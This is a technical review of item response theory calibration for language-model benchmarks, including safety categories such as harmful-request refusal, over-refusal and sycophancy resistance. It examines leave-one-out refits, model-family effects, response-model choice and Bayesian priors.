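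The panel has nine models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters: three Qwen models, three Gemma models, two Mistral models and one Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own model R1. Wang and colleagues included at most three models from any family so that no family's quirks would dominate the item difficulties. They calibrated four categories of behaviour separately: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look dangerous (over-refusal), following explicit constraints such as a word limit, and keeping a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one (sycophancy resistance).

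Each category began with 500 items. Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293, 299, 183 and 416 items in the four categories. They fitted a 1PL model to these items, which they call anchor items, by joint maximum likelihood, with the nine abilities constrained to sum to zero.

The filter removes some items that have a finite difficulty, as well as those that have none. An item that eight models always pass and one always fails has a finite 1PL difficulty, the value at which the expected pass rate is eight ninths. Wang and colleagues treat this difficulty as impossible to estimate because they calculate the item's information from the observed pass rates, which are all 0 or 1, rather than from the fitted probabilities. The filter therefore removes some of the sharpest disagreements between models before the stability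 checks begin.

### What forty trials add

With 40 trials on an item, a model that passes half the time has a standard error of 8 percentage points on its pass rate. If all nine models pass the item half the time, increasing from one trial per model to 40 reduces the standard error of the item's difficulty from 0.67 to 0.11 logits. This standard error includes only random variation between trials, not how much the difficulty would change with nine different models.

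The second error is probably larger. On responses withheld from the fit, the 1PL's predicted pass rates had a root-mean-square error of 0.22 to 0.26, depending on the category, while trial noise alone would produce at most 0.08. Much of the rest probably comes from particular models doing better or worse on particular items than their abilities predict. Near a pass rate of one half, an error of that size is about one logit. If nine models each deviate independently by about a logit, their average is off by about a third of a logit, and running more trials would not reduce that error. Related models will deviate in the same direction on some items, which makes the error larger.

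Repeated trials make these deviations visible. Suppose the 1PL predicts a pass rate of 50% and the true rate is 80%. A single trial misses the prediction by one half whether it is a pass or a failure, so the squared residual, scaled to average 1 when the prediction is correct, is always 1 and the error goes undetected. With 40 trials, the scaled squared residual averages about 15. On the constraint-following items, the squared residual averaged 1.01 on the single-trial scale, which would have looked like a nearly perfect fit.

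### Removing one model at a time

Wang and colleagues tested the calibration with a leave-one-model-out refit:

1. Select the items using all nine models and keep that selection fixed.
2. Delete one model's responses and refit the 1PL to the other eight.
3. Shift the new estimates so that they have the same origin as the old ones.
4. Compare each item's difficulty, and the ranking of the items, with the full-panel results.
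5. Hold the new difficulties fixed, estimate the removed model's ability from its own responses, and compare it with its full-panel ability.
6. Repeat for each of the other models.

The third step is necessary because each fit sets the mean ability of its own models to zero. In over-refusal, Qwen3-30B-A3B has an ability of −1.27, so the other eight models average +0.16. A refit without it sets their average to zero, which lowers every ability and difficulty by 0.16 even if the items have not changed. Wang and colleagues undo this by adding the difference between the eight models' mean ability in the full fit and in the refit. A shift is enough because only the origin of a 1PL scale is free.

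The results, in logits except for the correlations, were:

| Category | Lowest rank correlation of items | Median difficulty shift | 95th percentile of shifts | Largest ability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.992 | 0.115 | 0.438 | 0.034 |
| Over-refusal | 0.978 | 0.080 | 0.343 | 0.030 |
| Constraint following | 0.988 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.045 |
| Sycophancy resistance | 0.988 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.082 |

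The order of the items hardly changes, but each refit shares eight of the nine models with the full calibration, and this overlap keeps the correlations high. Abilities move even less than difficulties because each ability averages over at least 183 items, so errors in individual difficulties largely cancel. One item in twenty moves by a third to half a logit or more, which matters to an evaluator who wants to use that item.

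A few items moved much more, with the largest shift in each category between 10.4 and 13.9 logits. The filter allows such cases because it keeps an item if even one model has a middling pass rate on it. If the other eight models always fail the item, removing that one leaves no finite difficulty, and the estimate is just the value at which the software stopped. The problem is more common without the filter, where the 95th percentile of the shifts was 2.25 logits for constraint following and 1.93 for over-refusal.

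The models also differ in how much they influence the calibration. Removing Gemma-3-4B from the sycophancy calibration moved the median item by 0.029 logits, while removing Qwen3-30B-A3B from the over-refusal calibration moved it by 0.223. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger shift to Qwen3-30B-A3B's extreme ability, which pulls the panel mean. The alignment should cancel that effect, so either the figure comes from fits without the alignment, or the model refuses a different set of items from the rest of the panel.

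### Comparing the shifts with what the 1PL predicts

Some movement is inevitable even if the 1PL is true, because each pass rate comes from a finite number of trials. Wang and colleagues estimated how much with a parametric bootstrap. They treated the fitted abilities and difficulties as true and simulated a new number of passes for each model and item from the 1PL's probabilities. They reran the full calibration and all nine refits on the simulated data, with the same items and the same alignment. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times per category.

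In the simulations, the median difficulty shift averaged 0.029 to 0.035 logits. The observed medians were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones, and the observed 95th percentiles were 3.2 to 4.1 times as large. In every category, both observed figures exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated results, so trial noise is not a plausible explanation. Removing a model from the panel also removes its item-by-item strengths and weaknesses, which a single ability cannot represent.

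Deviations of about one logit are enough to produce shifts of this size. Removing one of nine models changes the average deviation on an item by roughly an eighth of that model's own deviation, which gives a median shift of about 0.08 logits. The bootstrap doesn't identify the source of the deviations. Wang and colleagues mention that each category may measure several abilities. Unequal discriminations or family item effects would also produce such deviations.

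Changing the estimator shifted the item difficulties more than removing a model did. Wang and colleagues refitted the items by marginal maximum likelihood and found median differences of 0.14 to 0.26 logits from the joint estimates, although the rank correlations were at least 0.994. In three categories, the joint estimates were about 10% closer together than the marginal ones. They attribute this to the known bias of joint estimation with nine models, but that bias pushes estimates further apart, and it should be small with 40 trials per model and item. The marginal fit may have caused the discrepancy. Its 41 grid points for ability are about half a standard deviation apart near the centre, while the data determine each model's ability to within a few hundredths of a logit.

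### Richer response models on withheld responses

If the 1PL does not fit, an obvious next step is to try a more flexible response model. Wang and colleagues compared the 1PL with a 2PL, a 3PL and two multidimensional models, which give each language model two or three abilities and each item a separate slope for each ability. They withheld a random 10% of the model–item pairs, fitted all five response models to the rest, and scored the predictions for the withheld pairs.

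The richer models looked better on the data used for fitting. Wang and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter. A multidimensional model had the best BIC in all four categories, and the 2PL always beat the 1PL. The only richer model that did worse than the 1PL was the 3PL, and only on over-refusal.

The withheld pairs mostly reversed that order. The table gives each model's prediction loss (the negative log-likelihood) minus that of the 1PL, so positive numbers mean worse predictions:

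| Category | 2PL | 3PL | Two abilities | Three abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | +53 | −388 | +6,548 | +7,260 |
| Over-refusal | +722 | +493 | +4,799 | +11,919 |
| Constraint following | +442 | +107 | +1,794 | +9,148 |
| Sycophancy resistance | +683 | +411 | +2,898 | +5,625 |

The 2PL's worst result was a modest loss of about 0.07 per withheld trial, on over-refusal. The multidimensional models did much worse. On constraint following, the model with three abilities raised the typical error in a predicted pass rate from 0.26 to 0.38.

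A richer response model can fit better and predict worse because each item's curve is fitted to only nine points, one per language model. Take an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and nine language models spread evenly between abilities of −1 and 1, which is about the panel's spread in three of the categories. If trial noise were the only error, 40 trials per model would give the discrimination a standard error of 0.18. If each model also deviates by about one logit on the item, the actual standard error is about 0.55, and the estimate could easily come out near 0 or above 2. The 2PL has no separate term for these deviations, so they affect the estimated slope. That slope is then used to predict the withheld model, whose deviation is different. Wang and colleagues limited discriminations to between 0.14 and 7.4, and a substantial fraction of the items ended up at one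 of the limits.

Shared ancestry adds to this problem. The three Gemma models have the three highest abilities on the panel in over-refusal and the three lowest in sycophancy resistance. If Gemma's training happened to cover one over-refusal item well, the 2PL would give that item a high discrimination. The nine points would then be closer to a comparison of one family with the rest than to nine independent observations of how success changes with ability.

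The 40 trials also explain why BIC did not detect the overfitting. A model's deviation on an item recurs in every trial, so fitting it improves the log-likelihood about 40 times as much as it would in one trial. BIC's penalty for each parameter grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. BIC therefore treats 40 repetitions of one model's deviation as strong evidence about the item.

The 3PL probably did better on harmful requests because it avoided a few very confident mistakes, in which case its success is not evidence of guessing. Its loss was 388 lower than the 1PL's, but its typical error in a predicted pass rate was slightly larger, at 0.250 against 0.248. If the only model that ever passes an item is in the withheld set, the 1PL is fitted to eight models that always fail the item and predicts a pass rate close to zero, so each withheld pass adds heavily to its loss. The 3PL's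 floor was at least 0.007, which limits the added loss to about 5 per pass. One or two such items could account for the whole difference. The comparison also used only one random selection of withheld pairs, so little can be concluded from the 2PL's deficit of 53 in the same category.

### The evidence for unequal discrimination

Other researchers working on safety benchmarks have argued for the 2PL. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls equal discrimination inappropriate because safety items differ substantially in how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues give more detailed evidence in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They fitted both response models to eight safety benchmarks, with one response per item from each of about 170 models. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the 2PL's gain in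 fit with the gain expected by chance, rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each parameter less than BIC does, also favored the 2PL on all eight. BIC favored the 1PL on seven of the eight, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to the size of its penalty.

These tests assume that the models are independent, and shared errors within families would exaggerate the gain in fit. The published figures imply a gain 2.6 to 5.8 times what chance would produce if discriminations were equal. For shared errors to explain the whole gain, they would have to reduce the effective number of models to about two fifths of the actual number on the benchmark with the weakest evidence, and to less than a fifth on the one with the strongest. Shared ancestry may well explain some of the apparent variation in discrimination, but probably not all of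 it on every benchmark.

This is consistent with the nine-model result, because items can differ in discrimination even when a panel is too small to measure the differences. Lord made this argument for using the Rasch model in small samples. By Thissen and Wainer's figures, the standard error for a discrimination of 1 is 0.20 with 170 independent models and 0.88 with nine. Also, the only 2PL that Wang and colleagues tested had hard limits on the discriminations. A 2PL with a prior that pulled the discriminations towards a common value might have predicted better than either the 1PL or the 2PL they tested.

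How much the choice of response model matters depends on how the estimates will be used. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the 2PL did better on both criteria and its discriminations ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, yet the abilities from the two response models correlated at 0.977. An evaluator who only wants to rank models on a common set of items could use either. The choice matters more for someone selecting a handful of items for a short test, because under the 2PL an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination.

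Wang and colleagues' second reason for preferring the 1PL is specific objectivity. If the 1PL is true, the difference in difficulty between two items is the same whichever test takers an analyst uses to measure it, so difficulties from one panel carry over to other models. But their own bootstrap is evidence that the 1PL isn't true. For a panel of nine, the 1PL's better prediction on withheld pairs is the more convincing reason.

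That prediction test withholds random model–item pairs, so every language model still contributes most of its responses to the fit. Stenhaug and Domingue (2022), in *Predictive Fit Metrics for Item Response Models*, distinguish between predicting a missing response from a known test taker and predicting all the responses of a new one. An evaluator who calibrates items to score future models needs the second kind of prediction, which withholding random pairs does not test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, also splits its data by response, and it keeps the 2PL as its simpler main model.

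### Five models from families outside the panel

Wang and colleagues partly did this by scoring five models from families that the panel lacks: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, granite-4.1-8b, phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R-7B. They kept the difficulties from the nine-model calibration fixed and estimated each new model's ability twice, once from all the anchor items in a category and once from a short adaptive test. The adaptive test starts with five items spread over the range of difficulty. Each later item is the one closest in difficulty to the current ability estimate, and the test stops when the estimate settles, after about 50 items at most.

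Seven of the 20 combinations of model and category fell outside the panel's range of abilities, judged by the estimate from all the anchor items. For six of them, Wang and colleagues added about 50 new items that the outside model passed roughly half the time. They gave these items to the panel, estimated their difficulties with the panel's abilities fixed, and then estimated the outside model's ability again:

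| Model and category | Panel range | Short test | All anchor items | Short test and new items | All anchor and new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon, over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
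| Falcon, constraint following | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy resistance | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |
| Falcon, sycophancy resistance | −2.44 to 2.18 | 2.40 | 2.47 | – | – |

Within the panel's range, the short-test estimate differed from the full-anchor estimate by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the category. Trial noise over 50 well-matched items would contribute only about 0.05 logits. If the outside model deviates by about a logit on each item, a test of 20 to 50 items would be off by 0.14 to 0.22 logits, close to what Wang and colleagues found. Outside the range, the average differences were 0.74 logits for harmful requests, 0.38 for over-refusal, 0.09 for constraint following and 0.71 for sycophancy resistance.

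The large misses on harmful requests reflect a shortage of hard items. If the 1PL held exactly, no anchor item could be harder than about 2.4, the difficulty at which the strongest panel model passes 20% of the time. A model with ability 3.60 would pass an item that hard 76% of the time, so its estimated ability depends mostly on occasional failures on items far below its level.

The short test can also fail to detect that a model is out of range. The method adds items when the running estimate goes more than half a logit beyond the panel's range, but the short test's final estimate does so in only four of the seven cases. On sycophancy resistance, the short test put Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, well inside the panel's range, while the full set of anchor items put it at 3.13.

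Adding items reduced the average gap between the short-test and full-set estimates from 0.68 to 0.31 logits across the six cases. Falcon's gap on constraint following grew from 0.10 to 0.23, and both estimates there rose by at least 0.38. Falcon's ability in that category is also uncertain because 22% of its responses hit the length limit, and those passed much less often than the complete ones.

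Closer agreement doesn't prove that the new scores are right, because both estimates use the same new items, and the panel is poorly suited to calibrating them. An item with a difficulty of 3.3 is more than two logits above the strongest panel model on harmful requests, so its difficulty is extrapolated using the assumed slope of 1. If the item's true discrimination were 0.5, a panel model of ability 0 would pass it 16% of the time, and the 1PL would estimate its difficulty as about 1.7. An outside model that passed the item half the time would then get an ability of 1.7 instead of 3.3. The 1PL is the safer choice for predicting within this panel, but its assumption of equal slopes matters most for models beyond the panel's range.

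The reported standard errors of the outside models' abilities leave all of this out. They average 0.02 to 0.03 logits with all the anchor items and range from 0.022 to 0.048 after the extra items. Wang and colleagues calculate them as if the difficulties were known exactly and the 1PL were true, so they reflect only the number of trials and how well the items match the model's ability. The final two estimates for phi-4 on harmful requests, 2.26 and 2.80, have standard errors of 0.026 and 0.048 but differ by 0.54 logits, about ten times their combined standard error.

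## Twelve to 47 models: what leaving out one model can show

Wang and colleagues' item ranking hardly changed when they removed any one of their nine models. Three studies with 12, 35 and 47 test takers report similar stability and treat it as evidence that their calibrations can be trusted. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the fit to all the models and the fit with one left out share most of their models.

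### Three refitting studies

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks to find difficulty ranges with too few items. For 21 of the benchmarks, they used 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers by overall score, drew one model at random from each tier, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item 4 to 32 times. They fitted a 1PL response model with standard normal priors, adding a guessing floor for multiple-choice items.

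Sun and colleagues then re-estimated the item difficulties on each benchmark 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and correlated the new difficulties with those from all 12 models. The average Pearson correlation over the 12 refits was at least 0.972 on every benchmark. The lowest Pearson correlation in any single refit was 0.914, and the lowest rank (Spearman) correlation was 0.909, both on logical deduction puzzles with three objects. They concluded that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates.

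Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) added models instead. Their method, *RIDE*, rewrites mathematics questions to make them harder for language models, using IRT difficulties to learn what makes a question hard. They fitted a 1PL to 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions. They later gave the same questions to five more models and refitted the 1PL twice, first adding only the two weaker models and then all five. The Spearman correlation with the original difficulties was 1.00 both times. Kendall's correlation, which compares how many pairs of items keep their order with how many swap, was 0.997 and then 0.995. Li and colleagues concluded that adding a certain amount of new data changes the estimates little.

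Their calibration also includes 400 synthetic respondents. A neural network trained on the real responses generated half of them. The other half answer each question correctly with a probability equal to its observed pass rate. An example in the paper suggests that these respondents influenced the difficulty estimates. Two questions each had 13 passes from the 35 models, yet their estimated difficulties are 0.599 and 0.778. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater ability of the models that passed the first question, but a 1PL cannot produce that effect when every model answers every item, because the difficulty estimate then depends only on the number of passes. Random differences in the synthetic answers are a likelier cause. If the synthetic respondents stayed in place for the refits, the first refit shared 435 of its 437 respondents with the original, so near-perfect agreement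 is unsurprising.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, used a 2PL for continuous scores to calibrate a benchmark of 820 problems on which language model judges award partial credit. Their test takers were 47 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as a low or high level of thinking. They removed each configuration in turn, recalibrated the items on the other 46, and used the new item parameters to estimate the removed configuration's ability. The ability estimates shifted by a median of 0.024 logits and at most 0.063; they would have counted a shift of more than 0.3 as a failure. They concluded that the items are well calibrated and can be used to score future models without recalibration.

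Unlike the other two studies, this one compared abilities, which can stay the same even if the difficulties are badly wrong. Suppose all items had the same discrimination and every configuration had a score on every item. In Patel and colleagues' response model, a score on the logit scale would then be ability minus difficulty, plus noise. Errors in the difficulties would affect an ability only through their average over the 820 items, and the choice of origin fixes that average. With the origins aligned, the removed configuration would get exactly the same ability as before, even if the scores were random numbers. The small shifts are therefore weak evidence about the difficulties. They depend instead on factors such as changes in the discriminations, missing scores and where the origin is placed.

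### How much agreement overlap guarantees

Suppose the items do not differ in difficulty at all. Each model's result on an item is then pure noise with variance v, independent of the other models' results. Let S<sub>N</sub> be an item's pass rate over N models and S<sub>N−1</sub> its pass rate after one model is removed. The two averages have N − 1 results in common, so

$$\text{Cov}(S_N, S_{N-1}) = \frac{(N-1)\,v}{N(N-1)} = \frac{v}{N}, \qquad \text{Var}(S_N) = \frac{v}{N}, \qquad \text{Var}(S_{N-1}) = \frac{v}{N-1}$$

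Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation across items:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Noise alone would give a correlation of 0.94 with nine models, 0.96 with 12 and 0.99 with 47. When models are added instead, and without synthetic respondents, it would give √(35/37) = 0.97 for Li and colleagues' first refit and √(35/40) = 0.94 for their second. An evaluator with 12 models could therefore get a leave-one-out correlation of 0.96 even if all the items were equally difficult.

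The derivation assumes that models err independently, that their results are equally variable, and that there are enough items for the correlation to stabilize. It also uses pass rates instead of difficulties. This makes little difference for a 1PL with complete data, where an item's difficulty depends only on its pass rate, although the logit scale spreads out very high and very low pass rates.

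Removing a model can lower the correlation much more if that model varies more than the others. If model m has variance v<sub>m</sub> and the models' variances sum to V, removing m gives a noise-only correlation of √(1 − v<sub>m</sub>/V). A model that passes half the items varies more from item to item than one that passes nearly all of them. On the three-object puzzles, the pass rates of Sun and colleagues' models were mostly far from one half. A model that passed half the puzzles would supply about a quarter of the total variance, and removing it would lower the noise-only correlation to 0.87. Their worst result, 0.914, is hard to interpret because it falls between this baseline and the simple baseline of 0.96.

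Their averages are more informative. Real differences in difficulty push the correlation above the baseline, and the excess indicates how well the calibration would replicate. Suppose each model's result is the item's true pass rate plus independent noise of equal size. An average leave-one-out correlation of r then implies that difficulties from N entirely different models would correlate with the original ones at about

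$$R = 1 - (N-1)\left(\frac{1}{r^2} - 1\right)$$

Applied to Sun and colleagues' results, the formula gives:

| Benchmark | Average correlation after removing one model | Implied correlation with 12 different models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 0.9985 | 0.97 |
| Average of the 21 benchmarks | 0.9926 | 0.84 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.9902 | 0.78 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 0.9766 | 0.47 |
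| Logical deduction, five objects | 0.9723 | 0.36 |

The values in the right-hand column are rough because models of very different abilities are not equally noisy. Still, leave-one-out correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 correspond to very different calibrations, even though they look almost equally good. Twelve models seem to be plenty for the AIME24 items but far too few for the logic puzzles.

Leaving out one model does show that no single model drives the estimates. This is worth checking because a model could distort many items if the scoring software misread its answers, or if no other model passed those items. For this check, each item's shift in logits is more useful than a correlation, which can stay high even when a few items move a long way. Wang and colleagues reported these shifts and compared them with simulated ones, which accounts for the overlap. Correlations are also a poor guide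 to the spacing of items, which matters for Sun and colleagues because they use their difficulty estimates to measure the gaps between neighbouring items.

### Relatives that stay in the cohort

The formulas so far treat models as independent. Suppose k of the N models belong to one family that does better on an item by δ logits, and the other models have no such deviation on average. To a first approximation, the item looks easier than it is by kδ/N. Removing one member of the family leaves an error of (k − 1)δ/(N − 1), so the estimate moves by only

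$$\frac{k\delta}{N} - \frac{(k-1)\delta}{N-1} = \frac{(N-k)\,\delta}{N(N-1)}$$

Sun and colleagues' 12 models include three Qwen models, two GLM models, two Llama models and Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama. If the three Qwen models shared an effect of one logit that made an item easier for them, the item would look 0.25 logits too easy. Removing one of the three would move the estimate by only 0.07 logits, while removing all three would move it by the full 0.25. If every model in the cohort came from one family and shared the effect, removing one would not move the estimate at all, however large the effect.

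The problem is more serious in GIM. Its leaderboard lists 46 configurations of language models, alongside results for people working with AI. Many of these configurations are the same model at a different thinking level or numerical precision. GPT-5.4, for example, appears at four thinking levels. Grouping such configurations together leaves 18 models from four developers. (Patel and colleagues count 22, which matches if each reduced-precision version is a separate model.) For 41 of the 46 configurations, the calibration still includes at least one other configuration of the same model after that configuration is removed. The removed configuration is then scored using items calibrated partly on a near-copy of it.

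OpenAI has 15 of the 46 configurations, Google 14, Anthropic 13 and Meta 4. If OpenAI's 15 shared a one-logit effect on an item, the item's estimated difficulty would be off by 0.33 logits, but removing one of them would change the estimate by only 0.015. An evaluator can therefore learn little from the refits about how well the items would measure a model from a fifth developer.

In RIDE, 11 of the 35 original models are Qwen models, as are both models added in the first refit. The other three added models come from OpenAI and Mistral, which already had models in the original set, so Li and colleagues' test included no new developer.

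Li and colleagues also calibrated the questions on the 11 Qwen models alone. The resulting difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.284 with human difficulty ratings, compared with 0.342 for the main calibration. They attribute the drop to the small number of models, but the models also all came from one family, which could also explain it. Calibrating on random sets of 11 models from several developers would help separate the two explanations.

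### Disjoint halves and whole families

Other checks change which models the two fits share. The table shows the result each check would give if all items were equally difficult and the models were independent, and how shared errors within families would affect that result. N is the number of models, and k is the number of models in the removed family.

| Check | Correlation from noise alone | Effect of shared family errors |
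|---|---|---|
| Remove one model | √((N − 1)/N) | Mostly hidden while relatives remain |
| Random halves | 0 | Make the halves agree more |
| Halves that keep families together | 0 | Make the halves agree less |
| Remove one family | √((N − k)/N) | Appear as shifts in item difficulty |

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) checks its difficulty estimates by randomly splitting its language model graders into two halves, estimating difficulties separately in each, and comparing the results. It repeats this for ten random splits. No grader is in both halves of a split, so shared graders cannot explain any agreement between the two sets of estimates.

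Shared ancestry can still make random halves agree, even if no item is harder than another. With GIM's mix of developers, two such halves would correlate at about 0.78 if the effects shared by a developer's configurations varied as much between items as each configuration's own deviations. Paquin and Jain's random halves of 500 models agreed even better, at 0.992, but their 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so related models almost certainly ended up in both halves.

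Keeping each family on one side of the split avoids this, provided the evaluator knows which models are related. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* splits the models by owner, which keeps one owner's near-duplicates together, but two owners may have fine-tuned the same base model. With few developers, even a split that keeps families together is hard to interpret. If GIM's four developers were divided two against two, a low correlation could mean that families have different strengths, or that one half lacks models of the right ability for many items.

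Removing whole families uses more of the data in each fit. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) removes each developer's models in turn, using 122 models from 17 developers and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The average developer has about seven models, so noise alone would give a correlation of 0.97. As with single models, the shifts of individual items are more informative than the correlation.

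The same study also drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models, with replacement. The estimates correlated at 0.992 on average for difficulty and 0.973 for discrimination. These correlations are much better evidence than they would be after removing one model, because each sample contains only about 55 different models. If the comparison was with estimates from all 122, noise alone would give a correlation of about 0.61. But random sampling rarely removes all of a large model family, and the researchers caution that their findings do not establish that the models are independent.

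None of these checks can detect an error that all families share, such as one caused by a false claim in every developer's training data.

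## Thirteen models from four companies: what priors supply

Refitting a calibration can show that an estimate is unstable, but unlike a prior, it adds no information about the item. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used priors to calibrate 84 programming tasks on 13 language models, including six tasks that no model ever solved. The paper's published checks let readers separate what the responses determined from what the priors supplied.

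### One item that every model fails

Suppose 13 models, all with an ability of 0, fail the same item. Under the 1PL, the probability of 13 failures at difficulty b is

$$L(b) = \left( \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}} \right)^{13}$$

This rises from 0.0001 at a difficulty of 0 to 0.97 at 6 and never peaks, so the responses alone give no finite estimate.

A Bayesian analyst multiplies this likelihood by the prior. With a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

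$$-13 \ln(1 + e^{-b}) - \frac{b^2}{2s^2}$$

Setting its slope to zero gives the most probable difficulty:

$$\frac{13}{1 + e^{b}} = \frac{b}{s^2}$$

The left side is the number of passes expected at difficulty b, which falls as the item gets harder. The right side is the pull of the prior, which grows as b moves away from 0. The two sides are equal at about 1.8 logits if s is 1 and about 3.5 if s is 3, so the same 13 failures imply a pass rate of 14% under the first prior and 3% under the second. Sampling software usually reports the posterior mean instead of the peak, which gives difficulties of 1.9 and 4.2.

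The prior matters much less when some of the models pass:

| Passes out of 13 | No prior | Prior with s = 1 | Prior with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite estimate | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The unsolved item is estimated to be 0.4 logits harder than the item with one pass under the narrow prior, and 1.2 logits harder under the wide one. Adding models would reduce the prior's influence only slowly. If 100 models of ability 0 all failed the unsolved item, its estimated difficulty under the narrow prior would still be 3.4 logits.

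### Fixed and hierarchical priors

In this example, the analyst fixes both the centre and the spread of the priors in advance. If the centre is wrong, the estimates share an error. Suppose every item on a hard benchmark has a true difficulty of 3, and the analyst applies the standard normal prior to the same 13 models. Just over half of the items get no passes, and their estimated difficulty is 1.8. About a third get one pass, and their estimate is 1.5. The rest have lower estimates. The average estimate is 1.4 logits too low.

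Mislevy (1986), in *Bayes Modal Estimation in Item Response Models*, called such shared errors "ensemble biases". He considered them more harmful than random errors, which largely cancel when an examinee answers many items. In the example, a new model scored on these items would get an ability estimate about 1.4 logits too low, no matter how many items it attempted.

A hierarchical prior estimates its centre from the data. The analyst assumes that the difficulties come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gives μ and σ priors. On the hard benchmark, the overall pass rate of 5% would put μ near 3, and the difficulty estimates for items with no passes would shrink towards 3 instead of 0.

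This is partial pooling. Each item keeps its own estimate but borrows from the others, in proportion to how little its own responses reveal. If the item's own estimate has a standard error SE and roughly normal errors, the combined estimate is

$$w \times \text{own estimate} + (1 - w) \times \mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + SE^2}$$

Suppose 13 independent models each answer an item once, and their responses suggest a discrimination of 2. Thissen and Wainer's figures give the logarithm of that estimate a standard error of about 0.56. If the log discriminations of all the items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight w on the item's own estimate is 0.44 and the combined estimate is 1.4. With 1,000 models, w would be 0.98 and the combined estimate would be 2.0.

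Mislevy built a compromise called "floating priors" into the calibration program BILOG. The program estimates the centres of the priors from the data but keeps their spreads fixed. In his experience, a few hundred examinees and ten items were enough to locate the centres, while estimating the spreads took thousands of examinees and 50 or more items. When the program also estimated the spreads, with only weak priors on them, it sometimes produced a spread of zero, which would give every item the same value for that parameter.

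He tested the method on 1,000 simulated examinees and 20 items under the 3PL. For one easy item, the true discrimination was 0.9, the difficulty −1.3 and the guessing floor 0.26. Maximum likelihood gave 1.5, −0.6 and 0.44, while the floating priors gave 1.1, −1.0 and 0.27, all closer to the true values. The two sets of estimates fitted the responses almost equally well, so the data alone could hardly have shown which was better. Pooling made some other estimates worse. Another item had an unusually low floor of 0.11, which maximum likelihood put at 0.14 and the priors at 0.17.

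Partial pooling assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst knows nothing in advance that would distinguish one from another. Mislevy's example of a violation was pooling baseball players' batting averages with wheat prices to improve the estimates of the averages. His remedy was to pool within groups of similar items. The same reasoning applies to test takers, so language models from four companies are not exchangeable if the analyst knows which company made each one.

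### What the simulations support

According to König, Spoden and Frey (2020), in *An Optimized Bayesian Hierarchical Two-Parameter Logistic Model for Small-Sample Item Calibration*, Swaminathan and Gifford, as well as Mislevy, were among the first to propose hierarchical versions of the 2PL. Swaminathan and Gifford also advised against both very narrow priors, such as the standard normal, and very wide ones. Natesan, Nandakumar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes* that other researchers kept using both kinds.

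Natesan and colleagues compared three kinds of prior on simulated tests of 10 to 40 items with 250 to 2,000 examinees. "Matched" priors were the distributions that had generated the true parameters, which no analyst would know in practice. Vague priors had very large variances, and hierarchical priors estimated their centres and spreads. The typical (root-mean-square) errors for the 2PL with 250 examinees were:

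| Prior and method | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hierarchical, variational inference | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Hierarchical, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Vague, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| None, marginal maximum likelihood | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Using a hierarchical prior thus worked nearly as well as knowing the true distribution. With 2,000 examinees, all the Bayesian methods in the table had errors below 0.1 for both parameters.

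Two of the comparisons are less informative than they look. The difficulty error of marginal maximum likelihood stayed at about 0.40 from 250 to 2,000 examinees, although its standard error fell from 0.31 to 0.09. More data should have reduced the error, so the cause was probably a scaling or software problem. In the 1PL simulations, the vague prior gave a difficulty error of 1.39 with Markov chain Monte Carlo but only 0.15 with variational inference. Both methods approximate the same posterior, which suggests that the sampler, not the prior, caused the larger error.

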